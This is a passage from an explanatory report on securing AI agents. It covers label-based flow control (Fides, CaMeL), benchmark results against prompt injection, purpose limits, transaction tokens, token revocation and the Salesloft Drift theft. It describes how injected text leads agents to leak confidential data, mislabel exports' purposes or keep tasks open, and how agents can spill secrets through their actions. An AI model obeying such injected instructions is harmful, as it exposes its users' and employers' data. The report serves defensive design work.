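Some tasks require the planner to know something about the contents of the data. Fides can restrict the second model to answering "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether a letter contains a meeting request, which makes it hard for an attacker to pass an instruction to the planner. The planner can also read the whole letter, but its conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy may block later actions.

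Fides's usual checks wouldn't cover the route EchoLeak used to leak data from Copilot. Fides checks policies before tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, but Copilot leaked the data through an answer. Costa and colleagues say developers can check answers too when this assumption is wrong. Microsoft now suggests treating any displayed link to an unapproved website as a public channel.

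### Test results and costs

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, as the Progent researchers did with their system. The completion rates below are averages over the benchmark's four areas, from runs without attacks:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
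| Fides, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Fides, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped the attacks even for the ordinary agent. Fides recovered some of the work the checks would otherwise have blocked, though it still completed far fewer tasks than an agent with no protection. Some of this loss was intentional, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

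The zeros exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful against Fides with checks. The researchers reclassified them after inspecting them by hand. They had also labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, so the test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that a company would label its own data correctly.

A more capable model reduced the loss. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, so the loss may be smaller today.

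CaMeL's checks also reduce the number of tasks it completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning the checks on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. They built an agent in their own programming language, which tracks labels throughout. Their agent completed about as many tasks with its checks always on as CaMeL did without checks, and it resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. They tested it only on the banking tasks, so the result may not carry over to other work.

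CaMeL also needs more preparation. Developers have to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code to process that output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. Microsoft's software for adding labels to existing MCP servers requires an output format, a function that carries labels across and a policy for every tool. A company with hundreds of tools would have to maintain all of these as the tools change.

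*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents exaggerates how much the protections hinder an agent. The comparison doesn't let the protected agent ask for help, but it lets the unprotected agent do things that a real product would ask a person to approve. The researchers' system, Prudentia, builds on Fides and tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid violations. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without human help, and reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9. The researchers counted approvals but assumed that people would give them, so they didn't test whether people notice a bad request. Several of the researchers also worked on Fides.

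Another drawback is label creep, in which a result inherits restrictions from material that didn't affect it. If the assistant reads the margin notes and then writes a note about the meeting room, the cautious rule treats the room number as confidential. *Sightline* (November 2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced an output and drops the other labels. Under a policy like that of Fides, it blocked all 34 attack calls. That is encouraging, but if those calls were a random sample, the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

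Developers can already try this approach. Microsoft released Fides in its Agent Framework in May 2026 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, Microsoft, 2026), and GitHub has added experimental labels to its MCP server. GitHub's labels would block the earlier GitHub leak without confining an agent to one repository per session. The agent could read both a stranger's issue and a private repository, but it couldn't then post publicly on its own. However, the labels mark everything in a private repository as trusted, including any text from outsiders that staff have pasted in.

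### Who may release restricted data

A company sometimes has good reasons to release restricted data. Mara's pricing manager might show Acme one margin figure to justify a price increase. Security engineers call this declassification, and a flow-control system needs a rule for when to allow it.

One common rule lets data go to people outside its set of readers if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues reason that such a release can be assumed to be intentional. *Flowsh* (2026), a November design for agents that work through a command line, describes the same option. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams applies it in this order:

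1. Allow the message if the agent's context is trusted.
2. Otherwise, allow it if every member of the channel may read the content.
3. Otherwise, ask a person, and show which members would gain access.

This prevents an outsider from triggering a release, but it doesn't check whether the user is authorized to make one. Mara's own request counts as trusted. If she told the assistant to post the margin notes in a channel that included Acme's contact, the first rule would allow it, even though her employer has forbidden her to disclose them. Asking Mara for approval wouldn't fix this. The system has to check whether the release is within what she may delegate and, if it isn't, send the request to someone with the authority to approve it, such as the pricing manager.

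Restricting an answer to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve the problem either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the hypothetical example of a workflow that checks whether a draft has approval for external release. A "yes" contains very little information, but it could lead the workflow to send the whole draft outside the company. The release should depend on whether the person or document that supplied the answer had authority to give it.

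Approvals to release data should also be specific. Prudentia lets a user declare an e-mail trustworthy once, so an agent can carry out ten tasks listed in it without ten separate approvals. But Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users declassify private data this way, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The pricing manager might be willing to show Acme one figure in one message but not to make all the margin notes available for the rest of the task.

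### What recipients can infer

Reader labels stop the assistant from giving someone data from a source they may not read. They don't help when a recipient may read every source but nobody meant to reveal what the sources show together. Suppose that the following are open to all staff:

- a report that puts the annual profit on Mara's five accounts at $500,000;
- a second report that puts the profit on the four accounts other than Acme at $410,000;
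- Acme's contract, which is worth $600,000 a year.

The two reports differ by $90,000, so Acme's profit margin is 15%, a figure the company keeps in the confidential margin notes. All three sources are open to all staff, so the labels let the assistant send this result to any employee. A curious colleague could have done the same calculation, but an assistant that reads every report might include the answer in a routine summary without anyone looking for it.

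A cap on the number of reads wouldn't help, because three reads are enough. The company could add a rule that treats anything based on both reports as confidential, but someone would have to foresee the combination, and 1,000 reports have 499,500 possible pairs.

The assistant may also send the pieces in separate tasks. If it sends a contractor one report on Monday and the other on Thursday, each message could comply with the rules for its own contents. The system would need to track what each recipient already has. The research system GAAP keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, and *SPA* (2026) extends flow control to agents that continue from one request to the next.

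A recipient can also learn something from what an assistant does, even if its message contains no confidential data. Suppose the assistant runs this program:

```
ask_for_meeting = True
if margin > 20:
    ask_for_meeting = False
if ask_for_meeting:
    email(acme_contact, "Can we meet?")
```

If Acme's contact knows the rule, an invitation reveals that the margin is 20% or less. Fides is designed to stop direct copying, not this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would in effect stop an agent from sending anything public after it had read something secret.

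CaMeL does track such decisions, but Garby and colleagues found that it raises a variable's label only in the branch that the program takes. If the margin is 15%, the program skips the line that would have marked "ask_for_meeting" as secret, so the e-mail goes out. They also found that CaMeL does not track its retry loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. Their own language fixes the first problem, with a computer-checked proof that covers programs written by the agent itself. An observer may still learn a little from whether a program finishes.

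## Limits on purpose

Suppose Mara's company offers a prize to the account manager who has done most to keep a customer happy. On Wednesday, Mara asks the assistant to draft her entry from Acme's contract and letters. She had granted it read access to both until Friday for the renewal brief. The assistant could send the database the same request with the same token and show the draft only to her, so the limits on resource, operation, audience and duration would all allow the read. But Acme's contact wrote those letters to get problems fixed, and the employer may not want staff to use them to compete for prizes. Only a limit on purpose would allow the assistant to read them for the brief but not for the contest entry.

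A database can check the other limits against something it has. It compares the customer's identifier with the grant, the token's audience with its own address, and the expiry time with the clock. The reason for a request is usually missing:

```
GET /customers/acme?sections=contract,letters
```

This line would be the same for the brief and the contest. Surapani and colleagues point out that planning steps, retrieved documents and sub-agents can come between a user's request and the resulting action, so even someone who reads the agent's whole log may struggle to connect the two. The purpose can also change after the read. If the assistant keeps a copy of the contract on Tuesday, it can use that copy for the contest on Wednesday without contacting the database.

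### Purpose in privacy law and in databases

Purpose limits come from privacy law. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. A new purpose can therefore be lawful if it is close enough to the original. Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible, subject to safeguards.

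The GDPR covers information about identifiable people. If it applies to Mara's company, it protects information about Acme's contact, but not the profit margin on Acme's account. The company would need its own policy to restrict the use of the notes about that margin.

Database researchers turned the legal principle into something a computer can check. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun and Li distinguish the intended purpose of data, which is what people may use it for, from the access purpose of a request, which is what the requester wants the data for. The database allows a request if its access purpose fits the data's intended purpose.

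Byun and Li arrange purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. A small tree for Mara's company might be:

```
Any business purpose
├── Account service
│   ├── Renewal
│   │   ├── Renewal brief
│   │   └── Renewal meeting
│   └── Complaints
└── Staff rewards
    ├── Sales contest
    └── Bonus review
```

Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. The purposes for which someone may use it are

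usable = allowed↓ − prohibited↕

where ↓ adds everything below the listed purposes, and ↕ adds everything above and below them. Suppose the employer allows any business purpose for Acme's letters but prohibits the sales contest. The allowed list expands to all nine purposes in the tree. The prohibited list expands to "Sales contest", "Staff rewards" and "Any business purpose". Six purposes remain, including the renewal brief and the bonus review.

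Removing the purposes above the contest prevents the assistant from getting the letters for the contest by giving the vague but true purpose "Staff rewards."

The employer could instead allow only "Account service" and prohibit nothing. That would also exclude the bonus review. It would be safer, too, if the company later added "Advertising" as a new branch of the tree, because the letters would stay unavailable for advertising until someone allowed that use.

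A company can attach these lists to a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry, so Acme's letters and Birch's could have different rules. To state the access purpose, Byun and Li add a clause to the database query:

```sql
SELECT letters FROM customer WHERE name = 'Acme' FOR renewal_brief
```

### Declared, fixed and judged purposes

The tree is useful only if the access purpose is true. There are three main ways to establish it:

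| Method | Source of the purpose | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The agent states it with each request | The agent, its user, or an attacker who influences the agent |
| Fixed | The workflow or button that started the task determines it | A user who starts the wrong workflow, or a developer who labels one wrongly |
| Judged | A second model compares each action with the user's request | A user who misstates the task, or an attacker whose text seems to belong to it |

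A declared purpose is the easiest to build but also to fake. Byun and Li acknowledge that relying on it alone requires complete trust in users, so their database also checks whether a person's role permits the stated purpose. In one example, only marketing staff who handle service updates may claim that purpose, and only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. A similar rule would stop a warehouse worker from claiming to be writing a renewal brief.

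It wouldn't stop Mara, who may legitimately write briefs and enter contests. *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows* (Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, 2009) gives the example of a physician who reads a patient's file once for treatment and once for research. The person and role are the same both times, so neither reveals the purpose. An AI agent may also state the wrong purpose because it misunderstands the task, or because it follows an instruction in an old letter to label an export "renewal brief". Byun and Li report that their method adds little overhead, but that doesn't show how often people or agents would state a false purpose. A service with nothing to compare the stated purpose against will accept it.

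Jafari and colleagues propose that the purpose should come from the workflow, meaning the series of tasks in which the access takes place. In Mara's case, it could work like this:

1. A policy officer defines a "renewal brief" workflow, lists the data each task needs and assigns the workflow a purpose.
2. Mara presses a "Prepare renewal brief" button for Acme.
3. The system checks every access the workflow might make against the rules for the data.
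4. If all of them comply, the workflow starts. If even one doesn't, the system refuses to start it.

An injected instruction can't change the purpose here, because ordinary code sets it before the assistant reads anything. Mara could still press the button to get material for her contest entry, but she would have to do so deliberately, and the log would show a renewal workflow that produced no brief.

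Jafari and colleagues built a prototype but didn't test it against users who tried to cheat. Their design also assumes that someone can list the steps in advance, but an agent chooses many of its steps as it goes. Byun and Li had earlier pointed out a related problem, that assigning one purpose to each application fails for complex programs that use data for several purposes. A general-purpose assistant is such a program, so the employer would need to set a purpose for each task rather than one for the assistant.

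Some newer work, such as *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), adapts the approach to agents. In that paper's system, developers or language models write rules for each application in advance, with conditions that depend on what the user wants. The system sorts functions into three levels: those that are always harmless, such as reading the system time; those that are safe only under certain conditions, such as sending an e-mail; and those that may require the user's confirmation, such as resetting the system. The agent can then choose its own steps within these rules.

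Jafari and colleagues also noticed that a purpose can be too general even when it's true. A customer who gives a bookshop her address for delivery means only the delivery of her own book. Mara likewise has Acme's current renewal in mind, not every renewal brief the company will ever write. Tying the purpose to a single run of the workflow would express this limit, but the prototype didn't support it.

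### Task Shield and later tests of judged purpose

A user who types a request in her own words may not start any predefined workflow. A second model can then judge whether each action serves the request. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. A language model extracts a list of tasks from the user's messages.
2. It also extracts instructions from the agent's plans, its tool calls and the material its tools return.
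3. It scores how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores.
4. If the total is zero, Task Shield warns the agent and reminds it of the user's tasks. If the instruction is a tool call, Task Shield also blocks it.

Jia and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent and Fides, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge. Under the most effective of three attacks, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed 69.8% of its users' tasks during these attacks, up from 50.1%. The defence was weakest in banking, where 6.3% of attacks still succeeded. These are good results for a defence that doesn't need to recognise malicious text, but they come from one trial per task on a model that is now old.

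An action can serve a task without being permitted. Task Shield would probably approve reading the margin notes, for example, because doing so would help the assistant write a better brief. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore treats Task Shield's check as a test of relevance and not as an independent grant of authority. The threshold is also low, since any score above zero passes.

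Sometimes the task itself depends on outside text. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who says "Complete my to-do list tasks", which lets the list determine what the agent should do. If someone else can add an item to the list, the judge has no obvious reason to reject that item.

A later comparison suggests that this is a serious weakness, at least for small models. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gave models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the user's request and asked them to find injected instructions in tool outputs. They caught 54% to 78% of the injections on two benchmarks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless outputs. The best dedicated detectors did better. One of the models caught 69% of one group of attacks involving code but only 1% of injections related to the user's task. Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which told the models not to flag ordinary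 requests between people. The test covered only tool outputs, whereas Task Shield also checks the agent's actions. Larger models may also do better.

The usual benchmarks may also make judges seem more reliable than they are. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's next action in these tests typically depends only on the user's first message, not on what it finds while working. A defence can therefore score well by refusing anything the user didn't mention, but it would fail on real tasks such as the to-do list. *No More, No Less* (2026) introduces a benchmark that puts helpful cues and distractors in the same material, so an agent has to follow some of what it reads and ignore the rest.

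Even a perfect judge of this kind would accept Mara's sales contest, because she asked for it. Task Shield uses the user's messages as the standard for everything else. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) instead checks the user's request against three trusted sources: the organisation's rules, the role it gave the agent and the developer's design. If these conflict, the organisation's rules come first and the developer's design last. Mara's employer needs to check actions against her request to catch an outsider's instruction, and to check her request against company policy to catch the contest.

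### Carrying a purpose from one service to another

The component that establishes the purpose often isn't the one that holds the data. The assistant's request may pass through a gateway and several internal programs before it reaches the customer database. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, an IETF draft, propose a short-lived token that carries the purpose along this route:

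1. The assistant presents its ordinary access token to the company's gateway.
2. The gateway sends that token to a transaction token service, together with the purpose of the request and any details worth protecting.
3. The service checks that the purpose doesn't allow more than the original token did, and issues a signed transaction token that usually lasts for minutes or less.
4. Each internal program verifies the signature, the expiry time and the company's identifier, then passes the token on unchanged.

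Leaving out the expiry time and some other required fields, Mara's token might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "aud": "company.example",
  "txn": "acme-renewal-0417",
  "scope": "renewal-brief.read",
  "tctx": {
    "customer": "acme",
    "sections": ["contract", "letters"]
  }
}
```

The "txn" field identifies the transaction, and "tctx" holds details that no program along the way may change. The purpose is in "scope", which already has another meaning in OAuth. Earlier versions put it in a separate field, "purp". In 2025, reviewer Joe DeCock asked the working group to keep purpose and scope separate because developers already confuse similar terms. Fletcher replied that the token exchange standard on which the draft builds already uses "scope", and that OAuth never gave the word a fixed meaning. The editors later renamed "purp" to "scope". This saves a field, but developers can no longer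 tell from the field's name whether it holds a reason or a permission.

The signature shows that nobody has altered the purpose since the service issued the token, but not that the purpose was true. The token carries a declared purpose, though a signed one, if the gateway copies what the assistant wrote, and a fixed purpose if the gateway takes it from the button Mara pressed. The draft also leaves each program to decide what the purpose permits.

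Transaction tokens work only within one trust domain, a group of systems with common security rules. If the brief next goes to an outside mail service, the company needs another mechanism to preserve the context. The transaction token draft recommends a separate IETF proposal for this. Transaction tokens are also not a finished standard. Version 11 of the draft, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, appeared in July 2026. By September, the working group had reached consensus on it and planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December.

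*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that names the agent as well as the user and adds an optional field for the agent's operating constraints. When one agent hands work to another, the token service would replace the token and update that field while keeping the user's identity. The proposal is at a much earlier stage, and its May version was due to expire on November 23, 2026.

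Mara could also sign a statement of intent in her own words, such as "Prepare a renewal brief for Acme by Friday", and each service could check that later requests fit it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from a US think tank, proposes a chain of signed delegations that leads back to a real person. Each delegation could only narrow the permissions granted by the previous one. The comment reports that binding permissions to intent has achieved near-perfect resistance to injection on standard benchmarks, because an injected instruction no longer affects what the agent may do. That reasoning can hold for actions outside the stated intent, but an injected instruction to put a false price in the brief would still fall within it.

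Chen and colleagues use an example to show what OAuth lacks. Alice asks an assistant on Monday to plan a picnic, and on Tuesday it asks her for permission to book a park. The approval screen lists the permission but doesn't mention the picnic, so she can't tell whether the request is genuine. As of August 2026, OAuth had no standard way for an agent to attach a verifiable reason to its request that the approval screen could show. It also had no standard way to prove that a user had agreed to one exact action, such as booking a particular park for $25.

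None of these tokens or signatures controls what happens to the data after the assistant has it. Byun and Li deliberately left the flow of information aside. The label rule for readers could be extended to purposes, so that a document z made from x and y is usable only for purposes that both sources allow:

purposes(z) = purposes(x) ∩ purposes(y)

If the letters are off limits for the sales contest, a brief based on them would be too. The employer can also limit the data the assistant has to reuse. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a research system that gives a conversational agent only the user data its current task needs.

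### Whether a purpose label is only documentation

A sceptic could object that a purpose label adds no security by itself. Suppose Mara has two grants, one labelled "renewal brief" and the other "sales contest", and both let the assistant read the same sections and show the result to the same people until Friday. If the database accepts the same requests under either grant, the employer might as well delete the labels and write better limits on resources, operations and recipients.

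As a point about enforcement, this is right. A purpose restricts an agent only if some component translates it into a difference in what the agent may do. For the two tasks, the employer might choose:

| | Renewal brief | Sales contest |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Acme's contract and letters | Each account manager's total sales |
| Operation | Read | Read |
| Recipients | Mara and her account team | All sales staff |
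| End | When Mara accepts the brief, or on Friday | When the contest closes |

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, built a system that translates each user request into specific permissions. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the system issues a short-lived certificate for reading and summarising. It hides the export tool from the agent and refuses an export if the agent attempts one anyway. The certificate also restricts specific values, so a request to create an entry for 23.50 doesn't permit one for 2350. Only the user's message can determine what the certificate allows, and the certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions.

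In 306 trials with three models and 34 invented tasks, the system completed no unsafe action. It did accept some unsafe proposals as drafts, at rates of 9% to 27%, but didn't carry them out. A stricter version eliminated these drafts but did substantially less useful work. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main remaining difficulty is making the certificate precise. A certificate that is too broad can stay within the agent's permissions and still allow more than the user asked for, so deriving permissions from a task is a separate problem.

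A recorded purpose gives an auditor something to compare with the result, so the objection goes too far when it treats documentation as worthless. If the log shows 40 reads labelled "renewal brief" for a customer whose contract runs until 2029, the auditor has a reason to ask questions, even though the database's rules allowed each read. The label also makes misuse easier to prove. If Mara starts a renewal workflow to write a contest entry, she has broken a clear rule and left a record of it.

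The law can require a purpose even where software can't enforce one. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the principles in Article 5. It can hardly show that a new use of the contact's letters is compatible with the original purpose if it never recorded that purpose. But a false record can be worse than none. Byun and Li discuss P3P, a standard that let websites publish machine-readable privacy promises but provided no way to ensure that their internal systems followed them. They warn that an attractive policy without enforcement could expose a company to lawsuits and damage its reputation.

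A purpose can also determine when access should end. Once Mara has accepted the brief, the assistant no longer needs the Acme record for it. If she accepts it on Wednesday and the grant runs until Friday, an expiry date alone would leave the access open for two more days.

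## Limits on duration, and revocation

When Mara accepts the brief on Wednesday, the assistant may still hold a working token. Its access to the Acme record depends on four separate clocks:

- Token: runs from the moment the authorization server issues the token until the expiry time written in it, often an hour later.
- Grant: runs until Friday, unless Mara withdraws her permission sooner.
- Task: runs from Mara's request until she accepts the brief.
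- Facts: runs for as long as the circumstances behind her approval hold, for example that she manages Acme's account.

They can stop in any order:

| Event | Already over | Still running |
|---|---|---|
| Mara accepts the brief at 10:20, and the token expires at 11:00 | Task | Token, grant, facts |
| The token expires when the assistant has read half the letters | Token | Grant, task, facts |
| The employer moves Mara to other accounts on Thursday | Facts | Grant, task, perhaps the token |
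| Friday passes and the brief isn't finished | Grant | Task, facts, perhaps the token |

A database that checks only the token's expiry time will miss the other three. *Agentic JWT* (2025), which proposes a delegation protocol for agents, points out that services assume whoever carries a signed token is acting on the user's intent as long as the token is valid. That assumption is much less reliable when a language model chooses the steps.

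If a token remains valid after its task is finished, a thief could use access that nobody needs anymore. A token that expires too early can also do harm. If the assistant loses access after sending three of five meeting invitations, someone has to work out who hasn't received one.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth can keep tokens short-lived without making Mara sign in every hour. The authorization server issues two tokens, and only one of them goes to the database:

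1. Mara approves the grant. The server gives the assistant an access token valid for an hour and a refresh token valid until Friday.
2. The assistant presents the access token each time it reads from the database.
3. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the authorization server.
4. The server checks that the grant still stands and issues another access token, without involving Mara.

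The database can verify a signed access token by itself, which is fast, but it may not learn that Mara has withdrawn her permission. The assistant must return to the server every hour with its refresh token, and the server can then refuse to issue a new access token. This lets a provider cut off access without making every access token revocable, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) explain in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a December draft of NIST's token guidance.

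The server should also shorten the last access token so that it expires when the grant does. If the grant ends at 17:00 on Friday and the assistant requests a token at 16:40, that token should last 20 minutes.

The refresh token is much more valuable to a thief. Let L be the life of an access token, R the life of a refresh token, and d the time from the theft until someone discovers it and revokes the refresh token. A stolen access token works for at most L, while a stolen refresh token gives access for at most

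min(d, R) + L

The extra L is there because the thief can get a new access token just before the refresh token stops working. With one-hour access tokens and a 90-day refresh token:

| Stolen token | Revoked | Longest access |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Never | 1 hour |
| Refresh token | After 12 days | 289 hours |
| Refresh token | Never | 2,161 hours |

These figures apply only if the server accepts the refresh token from anyone and doesn't extend its life with each use. If the server also requires the assistant's cryptographic key, the refresh token alone is useless.

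An hour is enough for a program to copy the company's whole customer database. With the refresh token, the program can also look around first and come back for new data. A short lifetime therefore can't replace a limit on how much the assistant may read.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, a customer database. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, so anyone with a customer's tokens could reach that customer's data without one of its employees signing in.

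According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, found that the attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18, then searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025).

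Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company whose data the attacker stole, published a detailed timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 | The attacker logs in with a stolen credential and lists the types of record |
| August 13–14 | The attacker studies the support cases, counts accounts and users, and looks up the limits on requests |
| August 16 | The attacker counts the support cases |
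| August 17 | The attacker exports the text of the cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds, then deletes the export job to hide it |
| August 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

Shorter access tokens alone would have changed little, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens. At Cloudflare, a one-hour token that couldn't be renewed would have expired long before the export, which came 109 hours after the first login. But Drift would also have lost access every hour, and a chat agent that answers visitors at night can't wait for an employee to reconnect it. An attacker who already knew what to take could also have finished the export within the hour.

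A narrower grant would probably have helped more. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. That job might require creating support cases and reading a few, but probably not exporting them all. If Drift's tokens hadn't allowed bulk export, the attacker would have had to fetch the cases in smaller batches, and a cap on reads could have stopped that too.

Restricting the tokens to certain internet addresses might also have blocked the logins. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses, and it lists the addresses the attacker used at Cloudflare as malicious. However, the attacker had been inside Drift's own cloud systems and might have been able to send requests from there.

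### The token guidance of September 2026

On September 15, 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the final version of their token guidance. It is voluntary and mainly addresses federal agencies and their cloud providers. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that it includes these rules:

- Access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones.
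- Every token must name its audience, and services must reject a token that doesn't.
- Systems must never write tokens to logs.
- Organisations should replace the keys that sign tokens at least every 90 days in high-impact systems, and within a year elsewhere.

The rule on signing keys matters because someone who steals a key can forge tokens. Expiry times then offer little protection, since the thief can make a new token whenever the old one expires. The guidance cites an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 e-mails from one agency.

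In the December draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid exempted refresh tokens from the one-hour limit and set no fixed maximum for those that software uses without a person present. They recommended extra protections for these, such as detecting signs of theft and registering the devices that may use them. They also wanted cloud providers to let customers adjust how long tokens last.

Pogorelec (2026) notes in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that the final guidance makes providers responsible for issuing tokens securely and offering security settings, while customers must configure those settings and review permissions. If a vendor hosted the customer database, Mara's employer would still have to check what token lifetimes were set.

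The guidance covers the signed tokens that AI agents use but excludes the wider risks of giving agents access. NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines for those risks.

### Ending a grant with its task or after a number of uses

Ordinary code should end Mara's grant when she presses "Accept" on the brief. If the assistant decided when the work was finished, an injected instruction could cause it to keep the task open. The Friday deadline is still necessary in case Mara forgets to respond.

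A grant can also end after a set number of uses. A single-use grant suits an action such as sending one e-mail. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes SUDP, a research system in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A separate component, the custodian, holds the credentials and carries out only the approved operation, so the agent never has a credential that an attacker could steal and reuse.

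Use limits are harder to enforce when several agents share a task. The survey gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both obey their own limits, and the user ends up with two items. A shared record can prevent this:

1. Before buying, an agent asks the record to reserve one use.
2. The record checks that a use remains and subtracts it in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both reserve the last one.
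3. The agent sends its request with an identifier that stays the same if it has to try again.
4. The shop recognises a repeated identifier and doesn't fill the order twice.

Engineers have long used these methods in ordinary software, but an agent can accidentally defeat the last two steps. After a timeout, the model may make a new plan, such as splitting the order in two or using another tool. The new requests then don't carry the old identifier, so the shop treats them as new purchases.

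### When the facts behind an approval change

Suppose Mara approves an e-mail to Acme's contact on Tuesday, for the assistant to send on Thursday morning. On Wednesday, the contact leaves to join a competitor. The token and the grant may still be valid and the task unfinished, but Mara would no longer want the e-mail to go out.

A change in a tool can have the same effect. If a formatting tool starts sending its input to an outside service, using it discloses the brief to someone new, even though the tool's name and arguments may look the same. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues that a system should then reassess whether the existing grant permits the tool's new behaviour.

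One way to handle this is to store the relevant facts with the approval:

```
action: send renewal e-mail on Thursday at 09:00
valid while:
  acme.contact == "j.ortiz"
  acme.account_manager == "mara"
  mail_tool.version == "3.1"
```

Just before it sends the e-mail, ordinary code can compare these facts with the current ones and ask Mara again if any have changed. This works only for facts that some system records. Mara might have approved the e-mail because she had heard that Acme was unhappy, and no database would show that the rumour was false. The version check also depends on the tool's provider changing the version number when the tool's behaviour changes.

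### How revocation reaches each service

If Mara withdraws the grant at 10:20 and the assistant's access token expires at 11:00, several things have to happen before its access really ends:

1. The authorization server marks the grant as withdrawn.
2. It refuses the refresh token from then on, so the assistant can't get new access tokens.
3. The database stops accepting the access token that the assistant already has.
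4. Any service that opened its own session for the assistant closes it.
5. The employer revokes any new credentials that the assistant, or a thief, created during that time, along with access passed to sub-agents.
6. Someone tries the old credentials to confirm that they fail.

The authorization server can do the first two steps immediately. How soon the database stops accepting the token depends on how it learns of the withdrawal:

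| Method | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| The database waits for the token to expire | 40 minutes |
| It downloads a list of revoked tokens every five minutes | About 5 minutes |
| It asks the authorization server about every request | None after the server records the withdrawal |

Asking the authorization server about every request is the safest method, but it adds work, and the database can't safely answer if that server is down. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledged in the draft that it may be technically impossible to revoke all of a user's access tokens when services verify tokens on their own. They suggested that providers consider two unfinished internet standards for communicating revocations faster.

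New credentials created with a stolen token can be an even bigger gap. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, a post on a security company's blog, describes a test in which a CISA team used a stolen refresh token to create a new application credential. That credential still worked after the organisation's response, which had focused on the user's account. The formula for a thief's longest access no longer holds then. Wes recommends measuring the time from the revocation command until the last important system refuses access, which is a better test than checking whether the command succeeded.

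The Drift case shows that revocation can cover some connections and leave others open. The revocation on August 20 covered Salesforce, but the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail integration on August 9. Google confirmed this on August 28 and revoked those tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves in each application. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's first notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but gave no indication that anyone had stolen tokens.

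Salesloft eventually replaced all the OAuth client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated every affected token. It also took Drift offline from September 5 to September 16 to strengthen its security. Such broad measures are easier than finding each stolen token, but they interrupt service for every customer.

### What revocation can't undo

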